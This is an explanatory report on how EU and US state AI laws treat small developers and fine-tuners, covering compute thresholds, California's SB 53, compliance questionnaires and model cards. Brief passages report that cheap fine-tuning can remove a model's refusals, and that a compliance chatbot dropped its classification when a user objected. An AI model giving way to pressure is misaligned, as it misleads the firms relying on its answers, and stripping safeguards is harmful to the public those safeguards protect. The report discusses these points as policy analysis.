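**Enforcement.** The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the guidelines mention no lower maximum for small firms. The ranking company, which could be fined at most €45,000 over its software, would therefore face a much larger maximum fine as the provider of a model. The Commission seems to prefer talking to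 companies first. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it has relied mainly on technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers when these aren't enough.

The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models sets out specific measures for meeting these duties. Signing helps a small provider mainly because it doesn't have to work out its own way to comply. A provider that doesn't sign has to explain its measures to the Commission, for instance by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. A firm can opt out of individual chapters, but then it loses the benefits of signing for the duties those chapters cover.

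Signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption that the firm complies. The Act's introductory text says that small firms should have simplified ways to comply without excessive cost. A fine-tuner below the one-third threshold doesn't need to sign, because the code covers duties it doesn't have.

### Why the Commission chose compute

A fine-tuner can check whether the rule applies to them in a few minutes with a calculator. If the law required every fine-tuner to prove that a model's capabilities hadn't changed significantly, thousands of them would have to run tests, and many would need a lawyer to interpret the results.

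The Commission also links the threshold to the duties it triggers. A modification that takes this much compute has probably used a lot of data, which matters for the copyright duties, and has probably changed the model enough that other firms need new documentation. For models with systemic risk, the Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change.

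An earlier draft would have affected many more firms. The draft set the threshold at about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP for every base model, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. A firm could have reached that by training the 8-billion-parameter model on 63 billion tokens, for about $12,000. The final rule's threshold for this model is 80 times higher.

### What the rule misses

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. Hawkins and colleagues more than doubled one small model's compliance with harmful requests by training it on 1,000 harmless examples. The biology startup could make its model much better at a skill with dangerous uses with about $7 of computing, which is far below the threshold. Someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals would also stay far below it.

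For ordinary models, a lower threshold would do little to solve this problem, because the resulting duties are mostly paperwork. The startup would have to describe its protocols and publish a summary of its data, but it would not have to check whether the model could help someone grow a dangerous organism. The rule's weakness matters more for models with systemic risk, because their providers must assess and reduce the danger. A fine-tuner could strip the safeguards from an open-weight model of this kind using too little compute to take on any of those duties.

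Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update a model's documentation after a modification below the threshold. The law firm takes this to imply that the original provider remains responsible, even though it did not make the modification and may not know about it.

Modifications by different firms can also add up. If three firms train a model one after another, each using 30% of its original compute, the final version has had 90% more training compute than the original, but none of the three has become a provider. A single firm could deliberately stop just below the one-third limit.

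A fine-tuner below the threshold still has to comply with other laws. The ranking company keeps all its duties for high-risk software, and data protection law applies to any personal data in the training set. The Act also prohibits AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, regardless of how much compute was used to build the system. Providers must comply with this ban by 2 December 2026.

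### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Williams and colleagues looked for criteria that would identify risky fine-tuners without covering every fine-tuner. They wanted each criterion to indicate risk well, be easy to measure and be hard to game. None of the candidates below meets every condition.

| Criterion | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the developer | Easy to measure | Poor indicator of risk |
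| Compute for the modification | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes, such as removing safeguards |
| Training data about weapons | Targets changes more likely to raise some risks | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Changes to safeguards | Fairly good indicator of some risks | Doesn't show how large the change is |
| Gain in capability | Probably a good indicator of some risks | Requires testing, which is possible only after training |

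They also compared three ways to divide responsibility between fine-tuners and the makers of base models.

**Direct duties on fine-tuners** would let a regulator act against a dangerous modification itself. Even registration alone would show the authorities who is modifying which models. But the law would then cover far more firms, and compliance costs are hardest for the smallest firms to bear. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules because they expect nobody to check. A fine-tuner may also know too little about the base model to find the risks.

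Duties on the makers of base models would fall on fewer and richer companies than duties on fine-tuners. These companies could test in advance how modifications might make a model more dangerous, vet their customers, block fine-tuning on weapons data and share what they know about the model's limits. Many already do some of this. But a company can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded, and it can't predict every modification. Strict duties could also lead companies to prohibit harmless fine-tuning or keep extensive records of what customers do.

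Liability and voluntary guidance would avoid new regulation. Courts can hold a careless fine-tuner liable for a harm that no lawmaker predicted, but only after somebody has suffered it. The victim would have to prove that the fine-tuner was careless and that this caused the harm, usually with little information about the model. Guidance is quicker to introduce, but fine-tuners can ignore it.

Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and requiring the makers of regulated models to plan for foreseeable modifications. They say governments should watch for actual harm before imposing duties directly on fine-tuners. If those duties become necessary, they should cover only people who modify an already regulated model and who either knowingly weaken its safeguards or have other reasons to believe the risk has become unacceptable. These fine-tuners would register and show that the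 risk is still acceptable or that they have reduced it. Heavy use of compute would be one of several warning signs.

This would cover someone who uses little compute to strip the safeguards from a powerful model, which the one-third rule does not. But it depends on what the fine-tuner knows, so a firm could avoid the duties by not testing its model. It would probably miss the biology startup too, because a model with 8 billion parameters may be too small for the regulation to apply.

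Their suggested guidance for fine-tuners would be useful to a small firm even without a law. It includes choosing a base model whose maker provides documentation and accepts incident reports, and updating that documentation after every modification. A fine-tuner who suspects that a change has made the model more dangerous should assess the risk, with the maker's help if possible, and release the model only after reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

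## American laws that exempt small developers

Under the EU's AI Act, a small firm with a high-risk product keeps most of a large firm's duties but can do some of the paperwork more simply. American state laws on the most advanced AI models instead set thresholds, and a developer below them has no duties under those laws. An exempt firm only has to check that it qualifies, but the state then learns nothing about the firm's model, and nobody has to find out whether the model is dangerous.

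### California's two thresholds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

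The act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty or penalty | Who it applies to |
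|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
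| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Every frontier developer |
| Write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | Large ones only |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside testers' involvement | Large ones only |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models inside the company | Large ones only |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns | Large ones only |
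| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Large ones only |

A frontier developer with revenue of $499 million must therefore list the languages its model supports, but it doesn't have to assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The act sets no civil penalty if the developer fails to publish the list.

Both thresholds are high. At the A100 price used for the EU calculations, $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $390 million. Newer chips do the same work for less, but no small firm will reach the compute threshold by accident. Even Medvi, with $401 million in sales, would fall below the revenue threshold.

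Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In the act's opening findings, they wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that California may then need another law.

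### Whether a fine-tuner can be a frontier developer

Suppose three people fine-tune an open-weight model that its maker trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Their fine-tuning takes $10^{21}$ operations and costs about $4,000. Whether SB 53 applies to them depends on how two of its definitions interact.

The definition of a frontier model counts compute from "the original training run" as well as from any later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned version of a model over the threshold seems to be a frontier model too. Curl (2025) reads the act this way in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* and gives Airbnb as an example. The holiday rental company uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, and if it fine-tuned one that was over the threshold, it might technically become a frontier developer. Because its revenue is above $500 million, it would then have the full set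 of duties.

But the definition of a frontier developer is narrower, covering a person who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The three fine-tuners used one hundred-thousandth of that amount. On its most natural reading, this clause excludes them and would exclude Airbnb too, but Curl's article doesn't discuss it. The clause could also be read as referring back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training. That reading would count the original maker's compute as the fine-tuner's own, so the words about what the person "has used" would add nothing.

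A small fine-tuner is therefore probably outside SB 53. Even on the broader reading, it would have only the lighter duties, and it could meet the publication duty with a model card containing the required facts. Its main difficulty would be finding out whether the base model is over the threshold. Curl notes that Alibaba, for instance, hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was clearer on this point. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, the bill would have covered a fine-tuned version of a regulated model only if the fine-tuning itself took at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions. Curl suggests counting all the compute that went into a model but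 limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI business. Stating whose compute counts would help small fine-tuners more.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the act close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that large frontier developers are now those with revenue above $500 million, as in SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

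The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has two tiers of duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It will probably not cover a small fine-tuner because, like California's law, it defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. New York may clarify this point sooner than California because its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

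Congress has not passed a comparable law, and the bills introduced so far differ in whom they would cover. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, used the $10^{26}$ threshold without a revenue test, so a small lab with a model above that threshold would have the same duties as a large technology company. The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced the same month, would let people sue developers of defective AI systems under federal law, including developers far below any compute threshold. A federal law could also change California's rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

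### Colorado's repealed exemption

Colorado regulates how firms use AI to make important decisions about people, so its law matters more to a company like the Belgian one that ranks job applicants. The state's original AI law, from 2024, would have required employers and other deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and publish a statement about their systems. Deployers with 50 or fewer full-time employees could have skipped all three if they met certain conditions, according to a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2024).

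To qualify for the exemption, a firm could not train the system on its own data, according to TrustArc, which sells compliance software. A 20-person employer that bought a finished hiring tool could be exempt, but would lose the exemption if it fine-tuned the tool on its own past hires. This limit was sensible because a vendor's assessment may no longer hold after fine-tuning. The exemption also covered only deployers, so a 12-person company that developed such a tool would have had a developer's full duties.

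Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, and the state replaced it in May 2026. The new law drops the exemption for small deployers (Rice, 2026, *SB 189*) and contains no general exemption based on staff or revenue (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Senate Bill 26-189*). It in effect lightens the duties of firms of every size, because it also drops the main requirements from which small firms were exempt, and no firm has to run a risk management programme or complete an impact assessment.

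If the ranking company sold its software in Colorado, it would have to tell customers the software's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations and how a person should review its results. Customers would have to tell applicants that they use the software. If they rejected someone, they would have 30 days to explain the software's role in the decision. The applicant could then correct false information and ask for a human review, where this is commercially reasonable.

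Nobody in this process has to test the software for bias. The company must disclose only *known* limitations, so if it never runs the name-swapping test, it has no result to disclose. The duties are cheap enough for a firm of 12 people, but they help an applicant mainly after the software has contributed to a rejection.

The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, a date still current in late November (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Enforcement may start later because the AI company xAI sued over the original law. The court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce that law or its replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). Enforcement was still on hold in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

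Small firms are also unlikely to attract much attention at first. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise isn't binding (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). But until 2030, a firm will normally get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected. The legislature also budgeted only $46,190 for the first year of the state's legal work on the act, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time post.

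### Revenue, training cost or compute

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so benefits when laws exempt them, argues for revenue thresholds. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the firm's case against the two main alternatives.

They object to using training cost because several firms may share the work on one model. If one firm spends $40 million on the original training and another spends $10 million on fine-tuning, it's unclear whether the second firm's model cost $10 million or $50 million. They also estimate that up to 90% of the true cost comes before the final training run, in research, data preparation and failed attempts. Their example is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on about a million worked solutions from a stronger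 DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final run cost less than $1,000 and that all of the two companies' research behind it cost nearly $1 billion.

The lower figure may be slightly too low. If each solution averaged 1,000 tokens, the formula $6 \times P \times D$ gives $4.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or about $1,600 at the A100 price, and longer solutions would cost more. Whatever the exact amount, training cost is a poor legal test because a regulator could defend almost any figure between the lower and higher ones.

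Appenzeller and Perault object to compute thresholds because chips keep improving, so a threshold that once applied only to giant companies may later cover startups. They prefer revenue thresholds because a company with high revenue has usually succeeded in the market and can pay for lawyers and auditors.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and a cloud company can check the amount without seeing the developer's secrets. They don't think compute alone should decide which safeguards a model needs. Above the threshold, they would use better but more expensive measures, such as tests of what the model can do.

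They agree that smaller firms will cross a fixed threshold as chips improve, which is a reason to raise it. But there is also a reason to lower it, because better training methods let developers build more capable models with less compute. Their proposal also leaves a gap for fine-tuning, since it would count only the original training. They exclude fine-tuning because it takes so little compute, though they acknowledge that it can make a model significantly more capable.

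Revenue is an even worse guide to what a model can do. A lab that gives its weights away may have millions of users and almost no income. A young foreign lab may too, although California's rule on affiliates prevents a subsidiary of a large company like Alibaba from counting as small. Because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, a lab whose first product sells very well in January keeps the lighter duties until the following year.

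Some firms could develop a very capable model and still fall below both thresholds. Curl describes distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", as DeepSeek did with Llama. The student can rival the teacher with far less compute. Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute too, but a small firm would often be unable to find out how much that was.

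### The thresholds applied to three invented firms

A supermarket chain with $20 billion in revenue trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens to write product descriptions. This takes $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations and costs about $140,000. A 30-person lab with $4 million in revenue spends $300 million of its investors' money to train one of the world's most capable models on newer chips, using $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The last firm consists of the three fine-tuners from the SB 53 example, who start from a strong open-weight model and have $200,000 in revenue.

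| Threshold | Supermarket chain | Small lab | Fine-tuners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Training cost above $100 million | Exempt | Covered | Exempt, unless the original training counts |
| Compute above $10^{26}$ operations | Exempt | Covered | Exempt, unless the original training counts |
| SB 53's combination | Exempt | Lighter duties | Probably exempt |

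A revenue threshold alone is a poor way to find dangerous models, because it covers the harmless supermarket model and exempts the lab. It works better as a way to spare firms that can't afford compliance. Much of the disagreement between Andreessen Horowitz and the defenders of compute thresholds comes from these different aims. But even as a measure of what a firm can afford, revenue fails for the lab, which spent $300 million on training and could easily pay for safety tests.

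SB 53 imposes its full duties only on developers with both high compute and high revenue, so it doesn't cover the supermarket. Its weakness is that the lab has to publish some basic facts but doesn't have to assess its model. It would be better to use compute to decide who must assess catastrophic risk, and the firm's resources to decide how elaborate the assessment must be. This would follow the reasoning of Mougan and colleagues, who let a small provider choose a cheaper evaluation as long as it provides useful information about the risk.

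A compute test could also miss the lab. If distillation let it train an equally capable model with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, it would fall below every threshold in the table, but not below the EU's lower threshold for systemic risk.

No threshold in the table works well for the fine-tuners. A threshold that counts only their own compute exempts them even if they teach the model to debug dangerous experiments. Including the compute from the original training would cover them, but also a hobbyist who taught the same model to write like a pirate. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the model's abilities before and after fine-tuning, as the biology startup did.

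### The law that still applies to exempt firms

An exemption from SB 53 or the RAISE Act removes only the duties in that act. Laws on discrimination, defective products and misleading advertising still apply to small firms.

Colorado's new law states explicitly that complying with it is no defence against a claim under another law, and it preserves people's existing rights under product liability and consumer protection law. If an applicant proves unlawful discrimination, the court divides the fault between the developer and the employer. The developer is liable only if the employer used the software as intended. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. The ranking company could therefore have to pay for a bias that the law did not require it to look for.

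Under product liability law, someone injured by a defective product can seek compensation from its maker. American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. California's AB 316, which Curl lists, removed one possible defence for AI companies. Since January 2026, a defendant there can't avoid liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. If the pharmacy chatbot wrongly told a Californian customer that two drugs were safe to take together, the startup couldn't avoid liability by blaming the model. Records showing that it had tested drug questions and fixed the failures could help it argue that it had been careful.

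Consumer protection law can also penalise a firm for failing to test what it advertises. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against DoNotPay, a startup that sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check it. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits and stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional. The FTC finalised the order in early 2025.

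DoNotPay could have run a cheap first test by asking a few lawyers to rate a sample of its documents, as the Erlangen physicians did with their model's letters. The ratings might not have justified the slogan, but the company would have known that before using it in advertising.

The case against DoNotPay depended on what the company had promised its customers. A consumer protection agency has much less basis for acting against a hobbyist who uploads a free role-play model and promises nothing, even if the model is more dangerous than a faulty automated legal service.

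## Compliance questionnaires and model cards

Small firms first have to find out which of these laws apply to them, and many can't afford a lawyer. Free online tools offer to check this for the EU's AI Act in a few minutes. Fine-tuners who publish a model can also write a model card, a page that describes what the model is for and how they trained it. These are the cheapest assessments available because they don't require running the model.

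### Twelve compliance checkers

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, searched for compliance checkers as a software developer might. They found 45, inspected them in September 2025, and kept 12 after excluding those that were hard to access, little used, out of date or purely informational. One of the 12 is on the Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act and has a self-reported audience of more than 150,000 users a month. Another belongs to the European Commission.

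Eight of the tools are questionnaires, most of which choose each question based on earlier answers. Two are chatbots. The other two examine technical material, such as a model's benchmark results or its documentation.

Tao and colleagues wrote six test cases: emotion recognition at work (which the Act prohibits), software that screens CVs, an online shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They entered each case into the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports.

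The average report length ranged from 46 words for one tool to 1,023 for another. All eight tools gave a risk level and listed duties, but only four produced reports that established the user's role. An employer that uses hiring software might therefore get the seller's much longer list of duties and try to document software whose inner workings it has never seen.

The researchers also measured how cautious the wording was. A program searched each report for 213 words and phrases that signal doubt or conditions, such as "may". On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained at least one, compared with 13% to 23% in collections of mostly scientific text. The program doesn't measure whether the caution is justified. Some of it is, because a duty often depends on facts that the questionnaire didn't ask about. But the reports often didn't explain which fact was missing or how it would change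 the answer. A small firm can work out whether it is a provider from "you are a provider if you sell the system under your own name", but not from "you may be a provider".

The reports also gave little practical advice. Of 220 sentences with words like "must", "should" or "need", 168 gave no instruction a reader could carry out. Most of these only stated a legal duty.

### Which duties the tools cover

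Tao and colleagues checked the tools against 18 articles of the Act. The table gives some of the results, with a separate count for the eight questionnaires.

| Part of the Act | All 12 tools | The 8 questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 10 | 8 |
| High-risk classification | 10 | 8 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 9 | 6 |
| Risk management | 5 | 1 |
| Data | 5 | 1 |
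| Human oversight | 5 | 1 |
| Logs | 4 | 1 |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | 4 | 0 |

The totals make coverage of the later duties look better than it is because they include both chatbots, which can discuss almost any article if the user thinks to ask. A firm that fills in a typical questionnaire will learn whether its product is high-risk, but not whether its data or testing is good enough. Some of the tools, such as the one from TÜV, a German testing organisation, are meant only to classify a system's risk.

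Tao and colleagues recorded which articles each tool covered and described individual mistakes. They did not work out the correct answer for every report, because it can depend on detailed facts and exceptions, so the study doesn't show how often the tools were legally wrong. A tool could cover all 18 articles and still misapply them. The researchers also didn't observe what real firms did with the results.

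### Why a form can classify a product but not test it

The Belgian company that ranks job applicants could answer the classification questions from memory. It knows that its software scores applicants, that it sells the software under its own name, and that its customers are in the EU. These facts rarely change, and the Act's rules lead from one to the next, as in a branching questionnaire.

The company can't answer a question about bias in the same way. If a form asked whether its training data was sufficiently representative, a director who had never checked might tick "yes" in good faith. In the earlier example, only the name-swapping test revealed the bias. Seven of the eight questionnaires would produce the same report whether the company filled them in the day before that test or the day after.

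The other evidence-based duties have the same problem. A user can report on a form whether a recruiter is able to overrule the software, but only watching recruiters at work would show whether they ever do. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One questionnaire gives a compliance score based only on the user's own answers.

Badly worded questions can also lead to wrong classifications. In the TÜV tool, anyone who selects "real-time biometric identification" gets the result "prohibited". The Act's ban is narrower and concerns law enforcement in public places. To continue, a private company whose system falls outside the ban therefore has to falsely select "none of the practices mentioned". Another tool avoids the problem by asking specifically about police use in public places.

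Fine-tuners are among the harder cases to classify. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test of AI assistants' knowledge of the Act, rates as hard a question about a contractor that licenses an AI system, fine-tunes it on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. To find the contractor's duties, an assistant has to combine the rules on high-risk uses with those on when a customer becomes the provider. The test uses the law as of 1 May 2026, so it leaves out the July amendment. A questionnaire not updated since then would list the ranking company's deadline as August 2026 instead of December 2027.

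Language models might eventually help with the duties that the questionnaires skip. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests whether they can judge compliance with the articles on risk management, data, logs, oversight and robustness by reading a system's technical documentation. Even a model that did this perfectly would be judging only what the company had written about its software. If the company had never looked for bias, the documentation would contain no results on it.

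### Chatbots and assistants for small firms

A chatbot can explain a legal term or ask for a missing detail, which most questionnaires can't, but its answers are less stable. Tao and colleagues gave the same case to a custom version of ChatGPT running on two models. The chatbot wrongly classified the system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5.

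In another exchange, the chatbot again wrongly answered "prohibited". When the user objected, it changed its answer to "high-risk". The user was right to object, but a chatbot that gives way to pressure might also abandon a correct answer. A firm that didn't like being classified as high-risk could keep arguing until it got a lower category. A firm could also cheat on a questionnaire by going back and changing an answer, but it would then have to state something false.

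In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for small firms. It is a custom version of ChatGPT with added instructions, a guide to the AI Act, a list of example uses with their risk levels, and legal updates that a person has approved. They compared it with ordinary ChatGPT on 100 questions written with the help of a GPT model, and a lawyer reviewed the answers.

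| Lawyer's rating, out of 100 answers | TESSA | Ordinary ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fully matches the expected answer | 71 | 70 |
| Strong on legal accuracy | 53 | 67 |
| Strong on clarity | 99 | 92 |
| Strong on responsible, proportionate advice | 84 | 76 |
| Low risk of unsupported claims | 61 | 78 |
| Strong overall | 59 | 75 |

TESSA was clearer and gave more suitable practical advice, but the lawyer preferred ordinary ChatGPT overall. This is disappointing, especially since the expected answers came partly from a guide that members of the team had written and that TESSA could consult. A preliminary review with a language model was much more generous than the lawyer's, finding that 90 of TESSA's answers fully matched the expected ones. No small firms took part in the evaluation, so it can't show whether TESSA helps them comply.

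TAI Scan has been evaluated even less thoroughly. *TAI Scan Tool* (Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool meant to spare small firms a long questionnaire. After a short screening, the user enters the firm's role, the field of use, the type of system, the input data and the purpose. The software then finds relevant passages of the Act, and a language model uses them to assign a risk level.

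The developers tested it on four cases, two of which were the same system seen from the provider's and the deployer's side. It got all four risk levels right, but by the calculation used for the clinic's letters, that result is compatible with an error rate as high as 53%. An ordinary user also couldn't have run three of the cases, because the screening stops anyone who reports a prohibited or high-risk use, so the developers had to bypass it.

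The fourth case was a video game character, which TAI Scan correctly rated as low-risk. But the tool also listed ten "relevant" articles, including those on risk management, logs and human oversight, which apply to high-risk systems. A small games studio might think it has to comply with these and spend weeks on unnecessary paperwork.

The team has since produced a larger test, described in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model write 339 cases and used them to test a system that looks up passages in the Act. The system scored 0.87 on prohibited cases and 0.85 on high-risk ones, where 1 means finding every such case without a false alarm. This is much better evidence than four examples, but the cases may be easier than real ones. For instance, the instructions for the prohibited category asked for systems that explicitly break the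 rules, whereas a small firm is more likely to need help with a product close to the boundary.

### What Hugging Face pages say about the AI Act

A firm can learn its duties from a compliance questionnaire and could use a model card to show others how it has met them. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) looked for such information on Hugging Face. It used public records up to early September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

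The site had just over 3 million models, and 66% of them had a card, although the researchers checked only that the file existed. They also searched the documentation of datasets and demonstration apps, users' discussions, and the notes that developers write when they change a file. They found only 1,567 records that really mentioned the Act, including about one model card in 2,000.

Of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned it, 94% contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two. Some makers declared that their model complied, and others passed the responsibility to whoever used it. Few explained how a model complied. An employer who builds a hiring tool on a model whose maker passed on the responsibility gets none of the data descriptions or test results needed to fulfil those duties.

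Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think the lack of documentation calls for immediate action. They suggest that Hugging Face provide templates and automatically warn people whose documentation is missing. Templates would help, but the low number of mentions of the Act is less alarming than it looks. Nearly all fine-tuners stay far below the EU's one-third compute threshold, so they have no duties as providers of general-purpose models and nothing to report. The researchers also acknowledge that mentioning the Act is neither necessary for compliance nor proof of it.

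The few makers who wrote that the Act did not apply to them show how confusing it can be. One reasoned that its model wasn't general-purpose because training took less than $10^{23}$ FLOP, and treated this threshold as part of the Act, although it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. A model below the threshold can still be used in a high-risk product, whose provider then has the usual duties.

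Other users do little to correct such mistakes. The researchers found 15 discussions that alleged a violation of the Act, and one person had started ten of them. In three of those ten, other users reported that person for spam.

### What model cards say about safety

Model cards had gaps well before the AI Act. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 had a card, though these accounted for about 90% of downloads. Of the cards, 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation.

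In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang read 100 more recent cards. Over 90% described the model's architecture, performance and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise this as safety information being largely missing, which is accurate only if superficial mentions are excluded. Information was also hard to find, because the cards used 97 different headings for usage instructions.

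Cards for popular models look more complete, but their safety information is often vague. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% of the models had safety-specific fields. These fields often contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining what anyone had tested or when the safeguards fail. The amount of documentation for a model was almost unrelated to how often people downloaded it, so a maker who leaves out safety information seems to lose few users.

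Small fine-tuners document even less. Of the 1,253 fine-tunes and adapters of Llama-3.2-1B that Han and Takahashi collected for their audit, 521 had cards that passed the keyword filter. Of those cards, 436 described the training method, 148 described the dataset, and only 60 (5% of the original collection) described any safety aim or measure. Even those 60 may not help much, since the audit found that safety notes were a poor guide to how a model behaved.

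One reason for the gaps is that a fine-tuner who reports that a model complies with 45% of harmful requests may appear more careless than one who reports nothing. But Liang and colleagues found some evidence that detailed cards increase downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one of two batches, but there was no clear effect in the other, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday.

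Mamirov and colleagues suggest that software could make missing information more visible. Their software searched for public documentation on 50 models and used three language models to rate how complete it was, for less than $3 in total. It scores specific details higher than vague statements but doesn't check whether the details are true, so someone could score well by inventing them. It also deducts points if nothing is published about biological weapons or deception, whatever the model is for. A hobbyist with a role-play model would do better to spend the time on tests that suit role-play.

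### False reassurance and the value of a first step

Tao and colleagues warn that the checkers can create a false sense of compliance. A firm may file the report, tell its customers that it has checked the rules, and never test the product. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The closest evidence they cite is that software for writing apps' privacy policies can produce policies that are incomplete or don't match what the app does.

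The argument for these tools is that many small firms would otherwise do nothing. The founder of a hiring startup may not know that the law treats ranking applicants differently from sorting spam. Learning this in ten minutes for free is valuable, even if the tool's report is vague about everything else. Tao and colleagues recommend the tools for a first orientation but not as evidence of compliance.

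The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the firm would have done without the tool. Suppose 100 firms have a high-risk product without knowing it, and a questionnaire correctly warns 90 of them. If the other 10 would never have asked anyone else, they are hardly worse off, and the tool has done a lot of good. If they would have gone to a lawyer, they miss a warning the lawyer would have given them. The first case seems more likely for the smallest firms, so the tools are probably worth having. That changes once customers or investors accept the reports as proof of compliance, because a firm then has a reason not to seek further advice.

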